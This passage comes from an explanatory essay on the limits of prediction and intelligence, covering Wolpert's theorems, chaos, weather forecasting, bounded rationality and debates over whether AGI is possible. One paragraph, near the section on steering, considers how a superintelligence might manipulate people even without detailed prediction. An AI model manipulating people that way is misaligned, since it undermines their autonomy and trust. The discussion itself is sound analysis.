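A different device could predict the lamp by predicting the first device. Can two devices each predict the other? Suppose somebody asks Ada "Is Ben's answer 'yes'?" and asks Ben "Is Ada's answer 'no'?"

| Ada's answer | Ben's answer | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Ben |
| yes | no | Ada |
| no | yes | Ada |
| no | no | Ben |

One of them is always wrong, but this is a problem only if both can be asked these two questions at the same time. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Marshall describes this as each scientist having "free will", because the question Bob asks himself doesn't restrict what Alice can ask.

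Wolpert's second theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. If the first infers the second, it has some setup $x_1$ that guarantees $Y_1 = Y_2$. If the second infers the first, it has some setup $x_2$ that guarantees $Y_2 = -Y_1$. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history $Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1$, which is impossible. So if all the devices in a universe are distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others.

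The theorems are about certainty, but people usually settle for less. Guessing doesn't help with the lamp or the sequences, but *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) shows that two devices can do much better at predicting each other. Ada and Ben can't both be right when one gets the "yes" question and the other gets the "no" question. When they get the same question, both are right if their answers match on "yes" or differ on "no". In one version of Wolpert's example, both get the "yes" question in 94 per cent of histories, and each of the other three combinations comes up in 2 per cent. Somebody is then wrong in only 4 per cent of histories. Making the mixed combinations rarer still can bring both devices as close to perfect accuracy as desired.

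If separate coin tosses decide which question each of them gets, the clash comes up half the time, so on average at least a quarter of their answers are wrong. They could each be right 75 per cent of the time, or Ada could be right every time and Ben only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Wolpert gives a similar bound, in which the product of the two accuracies can't exceed a quarter when each is measured on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right).

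The limit matters most where predictors have opposing aims. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The players can't both reliably outguess each other, however clever they are.

### Errors that grow

Predicting an eclipse does not affect it, so the arguments of Popper and Wolpert give no reason to doubt that people can predict eclipses. But Laplace's intelligence also knew the exact position of everything, and no instrument can measure positions exactly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, lists several other sources of small errors, including rounding in calculations, unaccounted-for outside forces, random thermal motion, and quantum effects.

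Small errors often stay small. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten, drop whatever is in front of the decimal point, and repeat:

0.314159… → 0.14159… → 0.4159… → 0.159…

The rule is deterministic, but each step multiplies any error in the starting number by ten. Someone who knows the first six digits can partly predict the next five numbers, but nothing after that. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely gives three more digits, which extends the prediction by three steps.

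The same reasoning gives a forecast horizon for any chaotic system. Let $\delta$ be the initial error, $\Delta$ the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, and $\lambda$ the rate at which errors grow. After time $t$ the error is $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, as long as it is still small compared with the system. The forecast becomes useless at the time $T$ when

$$\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

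If the measurement gets a thousand times better, $\delta$ becomes $\delta/1000$. Since $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, the horizon moves from $T$ to $T + 6.9/\lambda$. The added time is about ten times as long as an error takes to double, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Each further thousandfold improvement adds the same amount.

Whether this is a serious limit depends on $\lambda$. Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the solar system, Laplace's favourite example, is chaotic too. But errors in the orbits of the inner planets take about five million years to grow by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, so a thousandfold better measurement would add about 35 million years to the forecast.

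### Pinball

Pinball is at the other extreme. Writing for AI Impacts, Heninger used it to show how quickly even a very precise forecast can fail. The calculation is easy for a simplified table where the bumpers are round, the centres of ball and bumper are 5 cm apart when they touch, and the ball travels 10 cm between bounces.

If the ball's path shifts sideways by a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ (in centimetres) and the ball hits the bumper nearly head-on, it touches at a point where the surface is tilted by an extra $\varepsilon/5$ radians. Tilting a surface turns the rebound by twice as much, so the ball's direction changes by $2\varepsilon/5$. Over the next 10 cm that takes the ball another $4\varepsilon$ off course, for a total of $5\varepsilon$. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about five, and by a little more after the first bounce, because errors in direction also build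 up.

A forecast has clearly failed once the error reaches 5 cm, by which point the ball may miss the next bumper altogether.

| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces until the error reaches 5 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.4 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6.7 |
| the width of an atom | 12.4 |

An intelligence that knew the ball's position to the width of an atom could predict about twelve bounces. Quantum mechanics would in principle allow it to locate something as heavy as a pinball ten million times more precisely, but this would add only ten bounces. In practice, random impacts of air molecules would spoil the forecast sooner.

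Thinking faster doesn't help, because even a predictor that could calculate instantly, which physics does not allow, would have to start from a measurement. So no intelligence that has to measure the ball can know the fortieth bounce before it happens, and two of them can't work it out by pooling what they know. Unlike the truth about the uncounted pebbles, though, the fortieth bounce is something anyone can learn by waiting and looking.

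### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to Jule Charney and colleagues, although people usually credit Edward Lorenz. In 1966, Charney's group reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolated a limit of about two weeks.

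Lorenz's 1969 paper gave a reason to think that no measurement could get past the limit. In the horizon formula, better measurements always extend the forecast, though each extra day requires a larger increase in precision than the last. Lorenz argued that errors grow faster on smaller scales. An error in a single cloud spreads to a whole storm much sooner than an error in a storm spreads to a continent. Suppose, for example, that halving the size of the smallest feature instruments can detect adds four days to the forecast, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total gain can then never exceed eight days, however good the instruments get.

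Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, as he later acknowledged. More realistic models give somewhat longer limits on forecasting. In one, a tenfold reduction in today's errors in the starting conditions would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others, simulations that start from nearly identical states remain more alike than randomly chosen weather states for about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

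Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. Given the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, GraphCast estimates its state six hours later, and repeating this step produces a longer forecast. They kept the model fixed and changed only the starting state. They ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, calculated how to adjust each number in the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. They began by fitting the first two days, then gradually extended the period.

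They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjusted starting states reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted up to 32 days. Those forecasts remained useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days, and were still measurably better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days.

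These were not ordinary forecasts, because the method works only if the weather being predicted is already known. Vonich and Hakim say that they have no way to find such starting states in real time. When they started GraphCast from nearly identical states, errors doubled about once a day. By the horizon formula, an error growing at that rate becomes about 130 million times larger in 27 days. If the real atmosphere behaves the same way, anyone who wanted a good forecast for day 27 might need to measure today's weather with errors that many times smaller than those they would accept in the forecast.

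It is also unclear whether the experiment tested Lorenz's limit at all. GraphCast's grid points were about 110 km apart, too far apart to represent the small-scale motions that he thought caused the limit, and the model doesn't show the rapid early growth of errors that his argument requires. But Vonich and Hakim suggest that if a model without those motions can follow the real weather for a month, small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather.

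But the adjusted starting states may be compensating for mistakes in GraphCast rather than getting closer to the truth. When the researchers gave the same starting states to another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some of the difference has other causes, such as Pangu-Weather accepting only one of the two starting moments, but the researchers concluded that part of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

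In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and instead adjusted the model separately for each of 36 forecasts. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one per cent as many as the model itself has, also reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent. Even a correction with 1,536 reduced it by 71 per cent. Such an improvement on one particular stretch of weather is not good evidence that the adjustment fixes the model's true faults, and the same doubt applies to adjusted starting states. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting.

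They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Over ten days, these changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent. These reductions are probably a better guide to what more accurate knowledge of the atmosphere could achieve, although the two models may share some mistakes.

So the two-week figure is not a proven law, and the experiments with GraphCast have not refuted it.

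### Steering without predicting

Someone who can't predict an outcome may still be able to bring it about. The predictor with the lamp can't correctly say whether the lamp will be on, but it can turn the lamp on whenever it likes by answering "no". Wolpert calls this semi-control, and it is enough for someone who only wants the light on. He reserves "control" for a device that both forces an outcome and correctly says what the outcome is, and his impossibility theorems apply to control in that stricter sense.

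Frequent corrections also make long forecasts unnecessary. Many people can keep a broomstick balanced on a fingertip for much longer than ten seconds, although nobody can say which way it will have fallen ten seconds after the person stops moving. They only have to predict the next fraction of a second. On the simplified pinball table, a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre allows predictions less than four bounces ahead. A machine that nudged the ball after every bounce would need to correct an error of only about half a millimetre each time. Human players do something similar when they catch the ball on a flipper, let it come to rest, and aim again.

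Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet, which it reached in 1985. This works only within the forecast horizon. To prevent a storm next month by releasing a little heat today, someone would have to know where to release it, which would take a forecast beyond that horizon.

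Averages are often predictable even when details are not. A casino owner can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but can closely estimate the year's profit. Meteorologists have found that averaging many forecasts, each run from a slightly different starting state, gives some predictive skill up to about 23 days ahead. Anyone can predict that next July in Paris will be warmer than next January. The economist Friedrich Hayek called forecasts of general features "pattern predictions".

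Heninger and Johnson add that even the averages of a chaotic system can't always be predicted. In some systems they drift unpredictably. In others the long-run behaviour depends on how the system starts, so an observer who can't measure the start precisely enough can't predict the averages.

Heninger and Johnson apply this to a superintelligence, by which they mean an intelligence with any amount of computing power and memory that is still bound by physical law. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they don't always. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they say nobody knows how far it affects the brain as a whole. If they are right, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people, especially if it needed precise control over a long time. This protection would be limited,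 because manipulation doesn't always require detailed prediction. A salesman can watch how a customer reacts to each remark before choosing the next, and a swindler can write to a million people without knowing which of them will reply.

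## How much does bounded rationality limit what an intelligence can do?

A chess player knows all the rules and can see the whole board, and under modern rules every game ends. She therefore faces none of the obstacles that limit weather forecasts or make the halting problem unsolvable. A computer could in principle find the best first move by checking every possible continuation, but nobody knows what that move is because the calculation would take far too long.

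In two papers published in 1955 and 1956, Herbert Simon built a theory of how reasoners with limited time, information and computing power make choices. He later called this kind of decision-making bounded rationality.

### Settling for good enough

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a rational person picks the best of all the options open to her. Simon pointed out that to do this, she has to know every option, what each one would lead to (or at least how likely each outcome is), and how much she values each outcome compared with the others, and then calculate which option is best.

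A driver with twenty parcels to deliver can order the stops in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all, but a method that builds up the answer from the best routes through smaller groups of stops needs only about 400 million steps. The driver also doesn't know where the traffic will be or who will be at home, and a faster computer would not give her this information. Nor would it settle how many minutes' delay are worth a litre of fuel, a question on which she may have no settled view.

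Simon thought people mostly do something simpler. One of his examples is a person selling a house, who decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. He called that price the seller's aspiration level, and he called this way of choosing satisficing.

Suppose she gets one offer a week, any price between £100,000 and £200,000 is equally likely, and each week costs her £1,000. Her aspiration level is £180,000. If the offers are £143,000, £171,000, £128,000 and £187,000, she sells in the fourth week and never finds out what a fifth buyer would have paid. Over many such sales, the averages for different aspiration levels would be:

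| Aspiration level | Weeks until sale | Sale price | Price minus cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150,000 | 2 | £175,000 | £173,000 |
| £170,000 | 3.3 | £185,000 | £181,700 |
| £180,000 | 5 | £190,000 | £185,000 |
| £190,000 | 10 | £195,000 | £185,000 |
| £199,000 | 100 | £199,500 | £99,500 |

A seller who holds out for the full £200,000 waits for ever.

An economist might still call this optimisation, with the cost of searching included. If the aspiration level is $g$ thousand pounds below the maximum, the seller ends up on average with $200 - g/2 - 100/g$ thousand. That is highest when $g = \sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$, so she should hold out for about £185,900. But to calculate this she has to know the range of offers, how likely each one is and what waiting costs, and most sellers don't. Simon suggested that people instead raise their aspiration level when good options turn up easily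 and lower it when they don't. In this example a rough estimate is enough, since any level between £180,000 and £190,000 leaves her within £1,000 of the best average result.

Simon's 1956 paper is about an even simpler chooser, an animal that wanders along branching paths looking for food. It can see $v$ moves ahead, $d$ paths lead on from each point, and a fraction $p$ of the points have food. With each move, about $d^v$ new points come into view. If the animal can survive for $H$ moves without eating, it must spot food within the first $H - v$ moves to reach it in time. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

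$$(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^v}.$$

Suppose an animal can last 30 moves without food, food lies at one point in a thousand, and four paths lead on from each point. If the animal sees two moves ahead, it starves 64 per cent of the time, compared with about one time in 800 if it sees four moves ahead. It heads for the first food it sees, without comparing routes or looking for the richest patch. How well this works depends on the environment. If food were ten times scarcer, an animal that saw four moves ahead would starve about half the time.

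### The best program for a given machine

Computers have limited time and memory too. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard of rationality that takes this into account. Rather than asking whether a machine makes the best conceivable choice, they ask whether it is running the best program that it could run. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(\ell, M, E)$ is how well program $\ell$ does on average in the environment $E$, a bounded-optimal program is

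$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E).$$

One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters. Suppose a letter arrives every second. One program reads addresses with 99 per cent accuracy but takes three seconds per letter, and another is only 90 per cent accurate but takes half a second. The less accurate program is better on this machine because the other one can't keep up. On a machine four times as fast, the more accurate program takes three quarters of a second and is the better choice.

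A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. But finding it may be very hard, and the engineer looking for it also has limited time. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on difficult enough problems, a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine. A program that wastes two thirds of its time can meet this standard, since a machine three times as fast makes up for the waste.

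### Chess and the limits of physics

In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated how many games of chess a computer would have to consider to play perfectly. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 1,000 ways for each side to make one move. If each side makes 40 moves, there are about $1000^{40} = 10^{120}$ possible games.

No computer could ever go through that many. Hans Bremermann argued in 1962 that physics allows a gram of matter to process at most about $10^{47}$ bits a second. Seth Lloyd derived a similar limit in 2000. A physical system with energy $E$ can move from one clearly distinct state to another at most $4E/h$ times a second, where $h$ is Planck's constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, $E = mc^2$, it would perform about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. Such a computer with the mass of the Earth would still need about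 $10^{37}$ years for $10^{120}$ operations. Lloyd later estimated that the whole universe could have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations since the Big Bang.

But many games pass through the same position, so a perfect player doesn't need to consider every game separately. Shannon put the number of positions at roughly $10^{43}$. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could step through them in a fraction of a second, if it had enough memory. Today's fastest supercomputers, at about $10^{18}$ operations a second, would need 300 million billion years. So perfect chess is far beyond existing machines, but these physical limits don't rule it out. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved the simpler game of checkers in 2007, proving that it is a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

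Chess programs surpassed every human player long before they came close to perfect play. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, a negligible fraction of all possible positions. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but it won 28 games and lost none because it was much better at judging which moves were worth examining. Stockfish lost games as both White and Black. Perfect play lets at least one side avoid losing, so Stockfish must have made mistakes, though no human player could have beaten it in a match.

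An intelligence can make useful choices even when it can't find the best ones. Nobody can use Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games to predict how well a program will play against people. The more important factor is how much each further bit of searching improves the choice. For someone selling a house, the gain from waiting for a better offer soon becomes smaller than the cost.

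An intelligence with flaws can still lose to an opponent who looks for them. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally plays better than any human. He had learned to exploit KataGo's errors in evaluating certain encircled groups of stones, a weakness found using another program.

### No free lunch

Judging which moves deserve attention takes learning, and learning has a limit that more computing power can't remove. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners do equally well on unfamiliar cases when averaged over all possible problems, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

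Suppose an island has eight kinds of berry, each either sweet or bitter. Two castaways have tasted six kinds, all sweet. One expects the remaining two to be sweet, and the other expects them to be bitter.

| The last two kinds | Correct guesses, expecting sweet | Correct guesses, expecting bitter |
|---|---|---|
| sweet, sweet | 2 | 0 |
| sweet, bitter | 1 | 1 |
| bitter, sweet | 1 | 1 |
| bitter, bitter | 0 | 2 |
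| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other way of guessing also averages one correct answer, however the castaway uses the first six berries. A learner that does better than chance on some problems must do worse on others. This supports the separate-gaps reading of the limit claim, since every learner handles some problems badly that other learners can handle well. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a similar theorem for optimisation, along with work on exceptions for continuous spaces and for coevolution.

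The average in the table gives all four possibilities equal weight. With a million kinds of berry rather than eight, nearly all the ways of assigning sweet and bitter would look like coin tosses. In such a world, nobody could learn anything about the next berry by tasting one. Real berries are different, because related plants tend to produce similar fruit. Likewise, the problems that people and machines face are not a uniform sample of all possible problems.

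A learner's inductive bias is what it tends to assume before it has seen any data. A convolutional neural network, for example, looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, which suits photographs because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere in them. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a good model exists for any particular computable function, even though no model is best on an arbitrary problem. He adds that if machines can learn from experience at all, this is a contingent fact about our universe. So the theorem rules out a learner that needs no assumptions, but not one whose assumptions happen to fit the world.

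### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

Some people think that machines face a much lower limit. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that no machine can ever match human intelligence, or even the general intelligence of a crow. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
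2. This requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system, so human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

By "impossible" they mean that there is a mathematical obstacle, as with the halting problem, not just that current technology isn't good enough, as with a fusion reactor that produces more energy than it uses.

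William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith never prove this. He notes that the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable ends in a contradiction, whereas they mostly show that known mathematical methods fail. Landgrebe and Smith add that a successful method would have to be a greater advance than Newton's and Leibniz's calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

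Landgrebe and Smith call a system "complex" if people cannot model it well enough to make the reliable predictions that technology needs. This makes step 3 true almost by definition, as Rapaport observes, but it makes step 4 much harder to establish. They would have to show that the brain is complex in this strong sense, and arguably that thinking is too, since a machine doesn't need to reproduce everything a brain does in order to think.

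Rapaport's main objection is that perfect models may be unnecessary. Landgrebe and Smith write that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine meant to replace humans in complex tasks in natural environments, but humans do these tasks without exact predictions. A self-driving car would be worth having if it crashed less often than human drivers, even without a mathematical proof that it would never crash. A balloonist doesn't calculate the motion of each atom in the balloon, and Simon's animal looks for food without a perfect model of its surroundings. Rapaport even thinks that leaving things out may be necessary, because a mind that tried to attend to everything could never act.

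AlphaZero is evidence against step 1, at least for chess, since it plays better than any human without a model of a human player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith call the success of its predecessor, AlphaGo, stunning, but they think the method works only in confined settings with fixed rules, such as board games. Conversation has no such rules, and they devote a chapter to arguing that machines will not master language. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they say nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. They expected machines to keep failing in obvious ways, such as missing a pun or answering a cry for help with a routine question.

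This prediction now looks wrong. Large language models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. In 2026 people hold long conversations with them about almost any subject, and the models usually understand a pun, or at least can explain it correctly. They can also do useful mathematics. This October, for example, ChatGPT helped people find record-setting Turing machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports one group's view that current language models already have general intelligence, and that we credit individual people with it on much weaker evidence.

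That conclusion is more controversial than the claim that the prediction about conversation failed. Language models still invent facts, and no robot can yet look after itself in an unfamiliar city as a crow can. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that a machine may give the right answers without understanding them, and Rapaport himself thought this was true of ChatGPT in 2023. But they argued that a machine without an adequate model of conversation would give the wrong answers. If it can give the right answers without one, lacking the model limits it much less than they supposed.

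### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Another argument, from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, does include a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She wants a program that behaves roughly like a person.

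The standard she has to meet is very low. Let $n$ be the number of bits needed to describe a situation $s$, let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours, and let $B_s$ be the behaviours that a human might show in that situation. Her program $A$, which must fit within some maximum length, succeeds if

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

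Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, which means that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. The difference can be enormous. When $n$ is 100, $n^2$ is only 10,000, but $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. Their proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Somebody supplies samples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and guarantees that either some short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable to tell which.
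2. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it these samples, treating the questions as situations and the answers as human behaviour.
3. Run the method many times and test the resulting programs on new samples. If a perfect program exists, at least one of the results will very probably do better than guessing. If not, none will.
4. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, she has no such method.

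The proof relies on the standard but unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks.

Guerzhoy says the mistake is in step 2. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can simulate efficiently, including sources that have nothing to do with people. The proof rules out a fast method that works on all such sources, but a method that fails on some of them might still work well on human behaviour. Guerzhoy says it has long been known that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples.

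The same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn the easy task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above a certain level, since nothing in the proof depends on the data being about human behaviour. Similarly, the delivery driver's problem of finding the shortest route is NP-hard in general, but by 2006 mathematicians had found a route through a particular set of 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter.

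Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and chess players make legal moves. To repair the proof, one would have to describe this structure mathematically and show that it is still too hard to learn. One possible repair that Guerzhoy considers relies on people's ability to follow complicated procedures, such as encrypting messages. No learner could predict the encrypted messages without the key, but neither could another person, so failing to predict them wouldn't make a machine less human-like. Children also learn to behave like the people around them from limited data, because they start with inductive biases that suit the task. Guerzhoy knows of no proof that machines can't have suitable biases too. He argues only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn all human behaviour, and doesn't claim to have shown that they can.

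Language models seem to meet Ingenia's low standard easily. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about $10^{148}$ possible 100-character messages. Even if $10^{50}$ of them were acceptable replies to some remark, a random message would have only one chance in $10^{98}$ of being acceptable. The language models of 2026 reply acceptably to most everyday remarks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what happens as $n$ grows without limit. But for the same reason, we can't use the theorem alone to predict how well a machine will do in situations of the size that people face.

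Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems would seem human-like in casual use but that rigorous tests would reveal large differences. They may well be right, but the differences matter more to psychologists who want to use these systems as models of the mind than to people who want a job done. For example, AlphaZero would fail a rigorous test of whether it plays chess like a human, partly because it plays much better than humans do.

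## Can humans understand whatever another intelligence can?

AlphaZero beats every human at chess. Some of its advantage is speed, but some may come from ideas no human player has had. People might be able to learn these ideas, or the ideas might be as far beyond them as prime numbers are beyond a dog. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to any truth or theory that it is by nature unable to grasp.

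### Problems and mysteries

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided unanswered questions into problems, which people have the concepts to tackle, and mysteries, which they may never be able to tackle because of how their minds work. He classed the question of what speakers know about the grammar of their language as a problem, and the question of what makes them say one thing rather than another as a mystery.

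Some questions that one species can answer are beyond another. Rats can learn their way through many mazes, but not through one where they have to turn right at every prime-numbered fork. Chomsky thought that humans must have limits too, because whatever gives a creature its abilities also restricts them. For example, the genes that make a human embryo grow arms also keep it from growing wings.

McGinn argued in 1989 that humans are cognitively closed to the explanation of consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but that people can't form a concept of this property. Observing the brain shows them only things in space, and introspection shows them nothing about the brain. He thinks inference doesn't help either, because the concepts people introduce to explain their observations are of the same general kind as the things they observe.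 This step is weak, since physicists explain their observations using quantum states, which are unlike anything that people perceive.

In an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Maarten Boudry reports Daniel Dennett's objection to the comparison with animals. A dog can't understand the question of whether there is a largest prime, let alone answer it. Humans can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, and can improve the question as they learn more.

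People can ask questions that they can't answer. Nobody will ever know, for example, whether the number of pebbles on the beach was odd or even. But if somebody could tell us that it was even, we would easily understand the answer. McGinn needs an answer that people couldn't understand even if somebody told them, and a convincing example of that is harder to find.

David Wolpert suggested a more radical possibility in a 2022 essay, *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* A paramecium, a single-celled organism, has no notion of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding physical reality might require some notion equally far beyond us. He also asks whether it is just luck that our mathematics describes the world so well, or whether we can't conceive of the aspects it doesn't describe.

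Dennett's objection doesn't apply to Wolpert, who is talking about ideas we can't even ask about. But Wolpert gives no reason to think such ideas exist, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence for them. Boudry accepts that some truths may stay beyond us in this way, but thinks it is arrogant to assume they will.

### Finding a theory and grasping it

Boudry and his colleague Michael Vlerick say that McGinn conflates the claim that people will never find the correct theory of consciousness with the claim that they may find it but never grasp it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* illustrates the second claim. In it, a computer works out that the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything is 42, but its builders have no idea what that means.

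Boudry's real example is quantum mechanics, which the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands. But physicists understand it quite well by the what-if test, because they can work out how an experiment's results would change if they closed a slit or moved a detector. They may still find the theory baffling, but people once found it equally baffling that the Earth moves. The answer 42 fails the test because nobody can use it to work out anything else.

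Boudry also thinks pessimists underestimate how far people can extend their minds. Instruments convert ultraviolet light and X-rays into something we can see, paper adds to our memory, and mathematics lets us represent things we can't picture. He imagines alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans would never learn about bacteria or curved space. The aliens would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since then. Boudry and Vlerick developed this reply in a 2020 paper with the physicist Taner Edis. Boudry concludes that anyone who says a problem can never be solved has to show why no combination of such tools could help.

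This is a good reply to McGinn, but the record of past success is biased, because people can list what they have come to understand but not what they have never thought of. Some of the tools also help people find a theory more than understand it. No scientist can keep track of all the processes that make up the climate, so computers do much of the work, and a computer model can give the right answer without anyone being able to explain why.

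Boudry adds that inquiry may gradually bog down, with each step taking more effort than the last, rather than stop abruptly. In *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, the mathematical physicist Ruelle (2022) describes a similar pattern in mathematics. Mathematicians thought a 255-page proof from 1963 was very long, but the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, completed in 2004, takes up 10,000 to 20,000 pages. Ruelle expects each mathematician's rate of progress to fall as proofs get longer, unless computers do an essential part of the work.

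### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any intelligence can. In outline, his argument is:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of any other intelligence.
2. A person with enough paper and time is a universal computer.
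3. So the only differences between a human mind and any other are in speed, memory and knowledge.
4. People can use machines to make up for a lack of speed and memory, and they can learn what they don't know.
5. So there is nothing that another intelligence can understand and humans can't.

Deutsch responds to the comparison with animals by arguing that small changes can make a system universal. Writing ever larger numbers in Roman numerals requires new symbols, but ten digits are enough to write any whole number once the position of each digit matters. Similarly, a laptop can do computations that a pocket calculator can't, but that doesn't mean a supercomputer can do computations that a laptop couldn't do with enough time and memory. If humans have crossed a threshold of this kind and dogs haven't, we can infer little about the limits of humans from the limits of dogs.

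Deutsch also compares belief in things humans can never understand to belief in the supernatural. That seems unfair to McGinn, who thinks consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation and that only the limits of our minds keep us from understanding it.

### Following a program without understanding it

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to understanding. Suppose a woman who has never played chess has AlphaZero's weights on paper and works out its evaluation of a single position by hand. This takes roughly 1.5 billion multiplications, so at one a second, without sleep, she needs about 48 years. She would need almost four million years to evaluate the 80,000 positions that AlphaZero evaluated in each second of play against Stockfish.

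Even if she lived that long, she wouldn't understand the move she arrived at. If someone asked what AlphaZero would have played with a pawn on a different square, she could only start the calculation again. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 when he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book.

Some philosophers reply to Searle that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. They may be right, but that doesn't help Deutsch, because if a person simulated a superhuman mind on paper, the simulated mind might understand something that the person didn't.

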